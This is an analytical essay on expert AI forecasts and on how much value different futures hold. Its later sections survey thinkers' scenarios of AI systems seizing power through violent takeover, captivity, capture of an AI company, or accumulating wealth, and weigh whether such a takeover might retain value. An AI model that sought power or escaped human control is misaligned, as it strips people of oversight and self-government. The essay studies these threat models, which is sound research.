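The tenth survey ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 in 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

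Rich countries would gain more economically. Their economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades, and the median expert expects 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Emerging and developing economies grew 4.4 percent in 2025, and the forecast for 2050 is close to 6 percent, about what they achieved in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off the route by which poorer ones have developed.

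A catastrophe question counts the deaths AI causes but not the deaths it prevents. The probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is four percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Because a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of today's 8 billion people, the extra risk amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases grows steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths, far fewer than the 32 million.

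But those diseases cause only a small share of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Preventing another 32 million deaths over 20 years would require cutting deaths from all causes by less than 3 percent. If the typical catastrophe killed everyone, the cut would have to be more than a quarter, and even that comparison would ignore the people who would never be born. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths could favor either scenario.

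### What the life ladder measures

The panel's most direct value metric was life satisfaction, which the polling company Gallup measures in more than 140 countries with a question called the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on now. One convention, which *The Cantril Ladder as a Measure of Well-Being and Life Satisfaction* applies to young refugees, counts a score of 4 or below as suffering and 7 or above as thriving.

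The population-weighted world average for life satisfaction was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely changed in over a decade. For 2040, most groups of panelists had median forecasts of about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. No group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

The ladder's zero is the worst life a person could have, whereas a value metric usually sets extinction at zero. To convert one to the other, we have to choose the step at which a life is no better than no life at all. A rise from 5.44 to 5.6 is a 3 percent improvement if that step is 0 and an 11 percent improvement if it is 4.

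The average also leaves out the dead. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity at random and the survivors were as satisfied as before, the average would stay the same. Longer lives don't raise it either, although someone who spends 95 years on a given step has 12 percent more lifetime well-being than someone who spends 85 years there.

It is also somewhat unclear what people have in mind when they choose a step. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) note earlier findings that scores are sensitive to comparison with other people. They varied the question's wording in an experiment that, according to Lund University, involved 1,500 UK adults. The original question made people think more about power and wealth than versions without the ladder and with different labels for the ends of the scale. Scores on the original also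 tracked people's sense of their own social status more closely than answers to a question about happiness did. When the wording changed, the step people said they would prefer to be on rose from 8.4 to 8.9.

If people judge their lives partly by comparison with others, average life satisfaction can stay flat while everyone gets richer. For the same reason, it might not fall if AI systems gradually took over decisions from all humans, because nobody would lose power relative to their neighbors. If a small group seized control instead, everyone else would lose power relative to that group and might notice.

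The top of the ladder, a person's idea of the best possible life, can also change. If AI let a few people live in good health to 150, others might raise that standard and place themselves on a lower step. If people lost all hope of governing themselves, a comfortable life under AI rule might come to seem the best possible, and their scores could rise even though that future might be a disaster compared with the best world humanity could have reached.

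### Why the forecasts are flat

The panelists' explanations partly support the idea that the scale is insensitive. Many noted that the world average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic or the recent inflation. That is a good reason to forecast little change, but it would apply almost as well to a future in which people lost important freedoms. Other panelists based their forecasts on how people would live. They expected the wealth from AI to be poorly shared, and some foresaw a "crisis in human purpose".

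The economic forecasts suggest that some of the flatness in the life satisfaction forecasts is real. About one person in seven lives in an advanced economy. If life satisfaction rose by one point there and stayed the same elsewhere, the world average would rise by about 0.14, to 5.58, which is within the range that panelists forecast. The average could hide a large improvement for the people experts expect to gain the most. The dates also matter, because the satisfaction forecasts stop at 2040, while those for growth and disease are for 2050 and those for life expectancy are for 2100.

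The concerned group in the 2023 study saw a better than one-in-three chance of a score above 8 by 2100, so not all the study's forecasters treated the scale as fixed. Their forecast allows for sixty more years of AI progress than the panel's, which could explain much of the difference between the two.

A median forecast also may not reflect unlikely disasters. Suppose a panelist sees a 90 percent chance that the world average will be 5.6 and a 10 percent chance that tyranny or collapse will push it down to 2. The median forecast is 5.6, slightly better than today, but the expected score is 5.24, which is worse. Panelists can therefore give a flat median forecast and still have serious fears about authoritarian rule. The institute could ask for a forecast that assumes several large democracies have turned authoritarian, to find out whether panelists think lost freedom would lower ladder scores.

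The panel's forecasts for other measures of benefit show more change. Panelists estimated how much US chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 under rapid progress. But people can depend heavily on a tool without being happier, and panelists noted that a minority of heavy users dominates the average.

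In the eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public. About 73 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts who hold both views could reasonably expect society to become more capable without people becoming more satisfied.

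In that survey, about 58 percent of experts expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public. However, people could get better at making decisions and still have fewer important ones left to make. The percentages also don't measure how large an improvement respondents expected.

### Whether rapid progress comes out ahead

To compare the scenarios on a single scale, let k be the share of the future's value that an AI catastrophe destroys. Let g be the proportion by which futures without a catastrophe are better under rapid progress than under slow progress. With the panel's odds for 2100, the scenarios have equal expected value when

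(1 − 0.10 × k) × (1 + g) = 1 − 0.02 × k

If a catastrophe destroys everything, rapid progress has to make the futures without one about 9 percent better to break even, compared with about 4 percent if a catastrophe destroys half of the value.

Someone who measures value by average life satisfaction would set g near zero, so the extra risk makes rapid progress worse. Someone who counts satisfaction over a whole lifetime, and assumes that the US gain in life expectancy holds worldwide, would set g at about 12 percent, which makes rapid progress better even if every catastrophe destroys all value. If rapid progress also adds a 25 percent chance of authoritarian rule that destroys a fifth of the value of the futures without a catastrophe, the gain falls to about 6 percent. Rapid progress is then worse if a catastrophe destroys all value, but still better if it destroys half.

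These calculations use medians from separate questions, which can't be combined into any one person's view. The results may not even match what most panelists would conclude. Suppose three experts each expect no catastrophe under slow progress but a total loss of value if one happens under rapid progress.

| Expert | Catastrophe under rapid progress | Gain otherwise | Expected value relative to slow progress |
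|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 5% | 1.03 |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Third | 30% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Medians of the two forecasts | 10% | 10% | 0.99 |

Two of the three experts think rapid progress is better, but a calculation from the medians makes it look slightly worse. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating a result for each person before taking the median, as it did when estimating AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe this century. The median share among the experts was about 67 percent under rapid progress and 30 percent under slow progress.

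In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, two to three times the experts' figures. The announcement contrasts the experts' low numbers with a 25 percent chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Amodei, although his figure wasn't limited to extinction. But the dashboard itself has separate forecasts for deaths and for human disempowerment caused by AI.

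## How much value is lost if AI takes over and people live

A separate forecast of disempowerment still doesn't show how much would be lost if it happened. In 2021, Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for worrying about AI in six premises, one of which addresses that question. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises hold by 2070.

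| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
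| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises are predictions about AI and how people respond to it, while the last is largely a value judgment. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five but gives the last 50 percent gets a total of 2.7 percent instead of 5.1 percent. Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't thought about the last premise very much.

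He also condensed the argument into three premises. The last is that AI systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gave that premise a probability of 20 percent, and the combined probability was again about 5 percent. In this version, readers who disagree only about the value of a future under AI rule can't tell which part of the 20 percent to change.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent but did not give new probabilities for each premise. If the last premise was still at 95 percent, lowering it to 50 percent would cut a total of 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. Carlsmith's uncertainty was much larger than this difference. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, he gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent. One reader suspected that the long chain of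 premises had made the total too low. Carlsmith replied that merging steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and he doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk.

A 95 percent chance of catastrophe also doesn't imply a 95 percent loss of value. Let v = 1 for the average future in which people stay in control of AI, and v = 0 for a universe with nothing of value. Suppose a catastrophe means losing at least half of the value, and the remaining 5 percent of cases lose nothing. If every catastrophe loses everything, the average v after disempowerment is 0.05. If every catastrophe loses exactly half, it is 0.525. The expected loss from Carlsmith's 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment is then 5.1 percentage points in the first case and 2.6 in the second, even though the sixth premise has a probability of 95 percent in both.

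### Life under AI rule

Considering particular futures makes v easier to judge. Commenting on the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, Greenblatt described five in which AI systems end up in charge and humanity survives.

- **Violent takeover with survivors.** AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, then leave the rest perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. Even that could support an enormous population of people who live as software.
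- **Near-extinction.** AI systems kill all but a small number of people, freeze fewer than a million in case they prove useful, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources.
- **Captivity.** AI systems keep people alive for a purpose of their own, such as gloating, and force them to do things they never agreed to.
- **Political takeover.** AI systems gain control of an AI company and then, through a partnership, of a powerful country. Killing people would at first offend their human allies. By the time they no longer need allies, they have nothing to gain from killing.
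- **Peaceful competition.** AI systems negotiate legal rights and earn most of the world's wealth and power through their work. They respect ordinary property but not humanity's claim to space.

Greenblatt thought people might disagree about how bad the political takeover and the peaceful competition would be, because everyone now alive could live a full life with reasonable resources. He still called both existential catastrophes. In all five futures, AI systems that don't represent human interests control most of the universe's resources and could easily kill or torture people.

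Whether the peaceful case counts as a takeover depends on the definition. In his later notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt excluded from his definition any power that AI systems acquire by trading with people, as long as they mostly keep their side of the deals, so his estimates of deaths from a takeover may not apply to this case.

Some ways of keeping people alive take fewer resources than others. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive only as software might take a trillionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach, much less than preserving the Earth would. An AI system with only a very weak preference for sparing people might therefore ruin the Earth and keep the survivors in a shelter or on computers.

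Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes a middle case in which humans end up like Native Americans in the United States today. They have lost a conflict and are poor, with little access to power, but they have the same legal protections as everyone else and keep some self-determination. The article reports an estimate of only about a 5 percent chance that something like this would work.

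### A billionth of the resources

Some people think value depends on how much of the universe serves ends that humans would choose. On this view, if humans keep a billionth of the resources, v is about 0.000000001, and the future is barely better than extinction. Greenblatt counted even the comfortable scenarios as catastrophes for a similar reason, since he was considering humanity's long-run potential.

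v is this low only if value grows in proportion to resources. If each tenfold cut in resources instead removed 5 percent of the original value, humanity would keep 55 percent of that value with a billionth of the resources, which is nine such cuts. People who think a few billion excellent lives would achieve most of the value we could hope for might accept a figure like that, but anyone who thinks a second happy planet is worth as much as the first will reject it.

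The low v also requires that AI systems do nothing worthwhile with everything else. Whether they would depends partly on what future AI systems will want and whether they will be conscious.

### What AI systems might do with the rest

In 2018, Christiano argued that an AI system that doesn't do what people intend could still use the universe in ways people would be glad of. He guessed that this would recover 25 percent of the value lost by building such a system, though more thought might move the figure to zero or to above 90 percent. If the loss would otherwise be total, v is 0.25.

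Christiano set a much higher bar for calling an AI system a good successor. He would have to prefer giving it control of the world over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of AI that does what people want. That implies a v of at least 0.9. He thought some AI systems could pass, for instance a civilization that had evolved inside a computer simulation much as humans did on Earth. He saw little reason to rank such a civilization's future far below humanity's if its members were willing to show other civilizations the same generosity.

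Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, quotes Christiano's less hopeful comparison to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing profit. Barnett is more optimistic. He uses total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being, no matter who has it. On this view, he argues, a person's desire for a luxury watch is no worthier than an AI system's desire for a paperclip, because fulfilling either could satisfy a conscious being.

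Barnett expects sophisticated AI systems to be conscious whether or not they share human preferences. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it may not be rare. He also expects AI systems to pick up many human moral concepts because they learn from human writing.

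He also doubts that humans would do especially well by utilitarian standards. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and many would rather leave nature alone. He expects people in control of AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. He concludes that the value of making AI share human preferences is very uncertain on this view and plausibly close to zero. That puts v near 1, and it could be higher if AI systems cared more about well-being than people do.

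Greenblatt replied that Barnett had paid too little attention to deliberate efforts to create good lives. He expects almost all value to come from such efforts and very little as a by-product of economic activity. Even two groups that try to create good experiences may disagree about which are best. By one group's standards, the other might get a hundredth as much value from the same computing power, or less, which would make v about 0.01.

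Human control could produce a lot of value even if most people were selfish. In one of Greenblatt's examples, 10 percent of people (weighted by wealth) want to use vast amounts of computing power for good ends, while the other 90 percent compete for status. If the status seekers mainly want land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the altruists can buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Another commenter, Rohin, supported Greenblatt with a toy model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humanity has a thousand of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, so AI that follows human values gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An AI system that takes over has S sets drawn at random. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and its weight would then be 1/S. The expected weight is therefore

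(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

regardless of S. If value is proportional to weight, v is 0.001.

The model treats AI values as a random draw, which Barnett disputes. He thinks creating many good experiences is a simple enough goal that very different minds could arrive at it. He pointed out that human values change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago. He argued that if a new draw of values is dangerous, people should fear their own descendants too. Rohin agreed that some possible descendants would be bad, but expected future humans to share more of his values than AI systems would, because they have more background in common with him.

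Carlsmith is skeptical that intelligence alone would lead AI systems to good values. If programmers build an AI system to lose at chess, making it smarter won't cause it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents would learn to cooperate for strategic reasons. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems would be far more powerful than the people hoping for their cooperation.

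Evidence that AI systems are conscious would raise Barnett's estimate more than Christiano's, because Christiano thinks an AI system's preferences matter far more to the long-run future than its own experience. A contented AI ruler could turn galaxies into something worthless, or create workers that suffer, which could push v below zero. Evidence that AI systems would choose to create good lives after long reflection would raise both estimates. Their present behavior is weak evidence of this, since an AI system can imitate human moral concepts without caring about them.

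The future in which people stay in control may also be worse than it looks. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. If mistreatment halved the value of a human-run future, the v of an AI-run future could rise from 0.25 to 0.5 without that future getting any better.

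### People now alive

For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the value lost depends mostly on how many people AI systems would kill and how well they would treat the survivors, and little on who owns distant galaxies. If half of all people die, as Greenblatt expects after a takeover, and the survivors live as well as they would have under human control, v is 0.5.

How much value is lost compared with today's world depends on how much wealth improves a life. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people might accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for the prosperity AI could bring. This holds if each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. If the benefits of income level off, people should be much more cautious.

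For example, suppose a takeover kills half of all people and makes the survivors ten times richer. Let c be income as a multiple of today's, and let a year of life be worth either 4 + ln(c), which keeps rising with income, or 5 − 1/c, which never exceeds 5. Both equal 4 today. A survivor's year is worth 6.3 on the first formula and 4.9 on the second, or about 1.6 and 1.2 times today's value. With the dead counted as zero, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6 times today's value, so the takeover is a loss on both formulas. If AI medicine also doubled the survivors' remaining years, the averages would double and the takeover would be a gain on both.

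Longer lives have this effect because they are measured in the same units as deaths, which is also why large risks can be acceptable in Jones's model when AI extends life. Barnett uses this to argue that a substantial delay to AI would probably harm people now alive if the risk of extinction or a similarly bad outcome is below one in three. He accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer. AI that did what people want could offer the same wealth and medicine without the killing, so the comparison isn't a reason to welcome a takeover.

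On this view, v would rise with evidence that AI systems would seize power without much violence, keep the Earth habitable and share their medicine. Whether the AI systems were conscious would not affect v. The political takeover in Greenblatt's list might score close to 1, while captivity could score below zero.

### The loss of self-government

A comfortable life under AI rule may still seem a terrible loss, because people didn't choose it and can't end it. Carlsmith objects to AI systems imposing disempowerment on people, but he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI, and he thinks some AI systems may eventually have legitimate claims to political rights. He fears that people will lose control before they understand the alternatives well enough to choose between them.

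The argument for keeping people in control is partly about consequences. Suppose a human-run future is worth 0.7 on some scale, and an AI successor would produce a future worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. An AI takeover then has an expected value of 0.5. If people keep control long enough to find out which kind of successor they have, they can hand over power if the resulting future would be worth 1 and keep it otherwise. This raises the expected value to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Christiano made the same point in 2018, arguing that people should prefer AI that does what they want even if they think another AI system would probably be a good successor.

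Under this argument, an AI-run future that happened to go well would keep its full value, but someone who values self-government for its own sake would disagree. If self-government counts for half of what makes a life good, people who live as well as possible in every other way but have no say in their future have a v of 0.5. Evidence that AI systems are kind wouldn't raise v, but evidence that they would let people veto major decisions, or would give power back when asked, could raise it a lot. Survivors with the legal status of Native Americans might then be better off than richer people whose AI rulers decide everything.

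This view has to account for how little self-government people have now. Most individuals have almost no influence on world events, and many live under governments they can't remove. But human dictators die, and their regimes can fall. AI rulers that can copy themselves and that hold all military power might never lose control, and that permanence could justify a much lower v than an ordinary dictatorship would.

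The table applies each view to Carlsmith's 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment. For the last two rows, it assumes that a takeover kills half of all people and that the survivors live comfortably.

| What has value | Average v | Expected loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that serve human ends | About 0 | 5.4 |
| Anything good AI systems do (Christiano's guess) | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| Total well-being, if AI-run and human-run futures are equally good, which Barnett finds plausible | 1 | 0 |
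| The welfare of people now alive | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Their welfare and self-government, weighted equally | 0.25 | 4.1 |

Two of the rows give the same loss, 4.1 points, but learning that AI systems would spare everyone would affect them differently. For people who weight welfare and self-government equally, v would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the expected loss would fall by a third, to 2.7 points. Christiano's figure would barely change, because it is about the rest of the universe.

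### Takeover by people using AI

Carlsmith's total excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a human takeover of this kind could be worse than an AI takeover. He observes that current AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behavior and can monitor them far more closely.

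But only some AI systems and some people would seize power, so we should compare those rather than the average of each group. Davidson thinks the values of future AI systems are much less predictable than human values, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose an AI system has a 70 percent chance of values that would lead to a future worth 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of values that would lead to one worth 0, for an average of 0.63. Suppose a randomly chosen person has an 80 percent chance of producing a future worth 0.5 and a 20 percent chance of producing one worth 0.2, for an average of 0.44. If only those with the worse values seize power, the AI-run future is worth 0 and the human-run future is worth 0.2.

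Davidson doubts that selection is this strict for AI. An AI system might seize power because its developers failed to make it cooperative and obedient, even if they succeeded in giving it good long-term goals. If half of the AI systems that took over had the better values in this example, their average would be 0.45, more than twice the human figure.

Davidson expects selection to favor bad human rulers, since people who want to rule the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI. But a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. He also expects AI rulers to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

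Davidson's case is weakest where it moves from today's AI systems to future ones, as he partly acknowledges. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward productivity and success instead of kindness. An AI system with a strong drive to finish tasks and use resources well might use the universe in a way that has almost no value to people. Davidson still expects such systems to have some good goals from the rest of their training, and he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. But developers directly train AI systems to be pleasant in conversation, so that pleasantness is little evidence of what a system would do with unlimited power.

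A reader of the original forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, replied that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had often discussed the question. The reader recalled that several of them had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. Greenblatt's argument about values supports that conclusion. Most humans like happiness, love and friendship, and a human ruler who thought carefully about what to do with the universe might reach an answer closer to what other people would want.

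The ranking also depends on what one values. Unless the risk of a sadist is high, someone who cares about people now alive may prefer a human ruler to an AI, because a human probably needs or wants other people around. For someone who values self-government, both takeovers are bad, and the main question is which ruler would be easier to remove.

These judgments affect policy because putting AI under the control of a few people could make an AI takeover less likely and a human one more likely. In the example, the value is 0.45 after an AI takeover and 0.2 after a human one. Cutting the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points therefore gains 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 points of expected value, while each added point of human takeover risk loses 0.8. The policy lowers expected value overall if it raises the chance of a human takeover by more than about 1.4 points. If the two values were reversed,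 the limit would be about 2.9 points.

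## The argument that most value is lost in futures where humanity survives

Estimates of how much value an AI takeover would destroy usually compare it with a future in which people stay in control. But that future may itself fall far short of the best one people could reach. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that it probably will, and that improving the futures in which humanity survives is therefore roughly as high a priority as making survival more likely. Forethought published this series of essays in August 2025, and Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of them.

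The expected loss from an AI takeover looks much smaller when measured against the best feasible future than against the average human-run future. Under Christiano's guess about what AI systems would do with the universe, Carlsmith's 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment means an expected loss of 4.1 percent of the value of the average human-run future. If that future is only a tenth as good as the best feasible one, the expected loss is about 0.4 percent of the best feasible value, while the human-run future itself falls 90 percent short of it.

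### Surviving and Flourishing

The model multiplies two factors to get the expected value of the future. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. On the value scale, extinction is 0, as before, and the best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

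In this sense, humanity would fail to survive if AI systems with no worthwhile aims ruled forever, even if billions of people were still living. But a future without humans can count as survival if morally valuable successors take their place.

MacAskill illustrates the model with 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing, which is close to his own view.

| Change | Expected value | Gain |
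|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | None |
| Surviving becomes certain | 10% | 2 points |
| Flourishing becomes perfect | 80% | 72 points |

The second gain is 36 times the first. With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the general formula is

Ratio = S / (1 − S) × (1 − F) / F

which here is 4 × 9. The ratio rises to 361 if S is 95 percent and F is 5 percent, and to 9,801 if they are 99 and 1 percent. It is above 1 whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing, so even someone quite pessimistic about AI can accept the argument. With even odds of Surviving and a Flourishing of 10 percent, the ratio is still 9.

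The ratio also depends on which outcomes count as survival. Suppose the 20 percent risk consists of a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 15 percent chance of worthless AI rule over living people. If only extinction counts as a failure to survive, the chance of survival is 95 percent and the average value of the surviving futures is about 8.4 percent. The underlying forecast is the same and the expected value is still 8 percent, but the quality gap is now about 207 times the survival gap.

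In a footnote to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay, MacAskill notes that people who are unsure of the two numbers may have an expected ratio well above their median one. That is true, but an average of ratios is a poor guide to what is at stake. If we give equal odds to the 36 case and the 9,801 case, the average ratio is about 4,900. But perfect Flourishing gains 85 points on average and certain Surviving gains 1, so the average gain from Flourishing is only about 85 times as large.

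Nobody can make either factor perfect, so small changes matter more in practice. With Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

The argument depends on the low figure for Flourishing, and MacAskill's estimate of it has changed a lot. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1 percent. He later raised it to close to 10 percent because of arguments about moral agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent, after further analysis.

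### Moral mistakes in a rich and free world

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They think few futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed for the best. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practiced slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, often without seeing them as wrong. Today, factory farms kill more than 70 billion land animals a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. Religious conservatives, socialists and opponents of abortion each see a different moral catastrophe in the present world.

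More wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. Future economies might run on conscious software that people own and use as they like. These digital beings could greatly outnumber humans and, even if they never suffered, have much worse lives than they might have had. But if they had full rights, including the vote, they could soon control society. People who think human values are especially important might consider that a disaster too.

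People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, a civilization devoted to friendship, art and discovery might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a universe of blissful machines could lack almost everything worth having if those other goods matter in themselves. Today the two views mostly recommend the same things, such as better health, which helps with nearly any aim. They would recommend different things once technology allowed people to design minds for a specific kind of well-being.

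Settling space raises similar problems. If the first to arrive could keep what they found, a few people might own most of the universe. If space were divided equally among everyone alive, some shares could go to people who have no use for a galaxy or who would use it to do harm. Some environmentalists might want to leave almost all of space untouched, which on other views would prevent most of the good lives that could ever exist.

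These examples show that moral views disagree about which futures would be terrible. But a society might happen to choose what a given view recommends, so the examples don't show that the best futures are rare on that view. Whether they are rare depends on how many such choices a society must get right and how much value it loses with each mistake.

### Value as a product of several factors

The value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one would make the overall value low even if the others were high. For example, six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

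In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others has a value of about 0.48, so the average future is about 6.5 percent as good. That happens to fall within MacAskill's range for Flourishing, but other ways of combining the same five factors give very different answers.

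| How the five factors combine | Average future | One-in-a-thousand future | Average as share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them, all independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.5% |
| Multiply them, all rising and falling together | 0.17 | 0.995 | 17% |
| Take their average, all independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% |

The second row is relevant because a society that reflects carefully about animals would probably also reflect carefully about digital minds. The third would suit someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the product plausible because many lives seem to work this way. A person with good health, money and friends but severe depression may be no better off overall than someone with an ordinary life. This is reasonable evidence that some goods multiply, though it gives little idea of how many independent factors a whole civilization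 has.

### If value has diminishing returns

People who think value levels off have a more basic objection. If a hundred billion free and happy people already achieve most of what matters, ordinary good futures are close to the best ones and Flourishing could be high. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "easygoing". They use "fussy" for views on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

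The clearest fussy view is that value grows in proportion to resources. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough either if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the best uses of matter and energy are far better than almost all others, just as a few experiences seem far more valuable than the rest.

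A view that puts an upper limit on value isn't necessarily easygoing. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve with diminishing returns is almost a straight line, so value still increases nearly in proportion to resources.

The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, in which case the result depends on how good and bad things combine. If we count them separately, with diminishing returns for each, a civilization spread over 10²² stars could bring the good close to its limit. But one star system's worth of misery might still cancel more than half of that good, so only futures almost free of suffering would be mostly great.

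The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what remains. This view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a future contains a million miserable galaxies and a larger number of happy ones that bring its total value to zero. Adding one happy solar system could then make the whole future mostly great.

That is a real problem, but the view that value is proportional to resources has one too, since it implies that a tiny chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and still think easygoing views are less plausible overall. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a later exchange with readers, Moorhouse described several views that resist the argument and said they were "not totally doomed".

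Uncertainty about which view of value is right doesn't settle whether a happy but modest utopia loses most possible value. Suppose we give equal weight to three views and score futures from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best future. The utopia scores 0.0001 on the proportional view and 0.8 on each of two views that put an upper limit on value. Its average score is about 0.53, which makes it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this calculation treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have cut the proportional view's influence on ordinary choices by the same factor, which seems absurd.

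Their example of two policies shows how much the method matters.

| Policy | Near-best future | Modest utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The cautious policy wins easily if the gap between extinction and the best future counts equally under every view. It wins narrowly if each view is scaled by how much its values typically vary. The ambitious policy wins by a wide margin when MacAskill and Moorhouse instead compare the views in pairs. An estimate of Flourishing therefore depends on a philosophical choice about how to compare the views, as well as on the views themselves.

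### What a low percentage means

A future with 10 percent of the best possible value could still be very good, because the best possible value is enormous. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse wrote that even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be far better than today's world, with real joy, freedom and discovery.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale covers only moral views that can compare any two gambles between futures and that satisfy the standard rules of expected utility. So someone who thinks a world of great art and a world of great happiness are incomparable can't give Flourishing a number. However, the argument doesn't require objective moral truths. Someone who rejects them can still ask how far the future will fall short of what they would want after careful thought.

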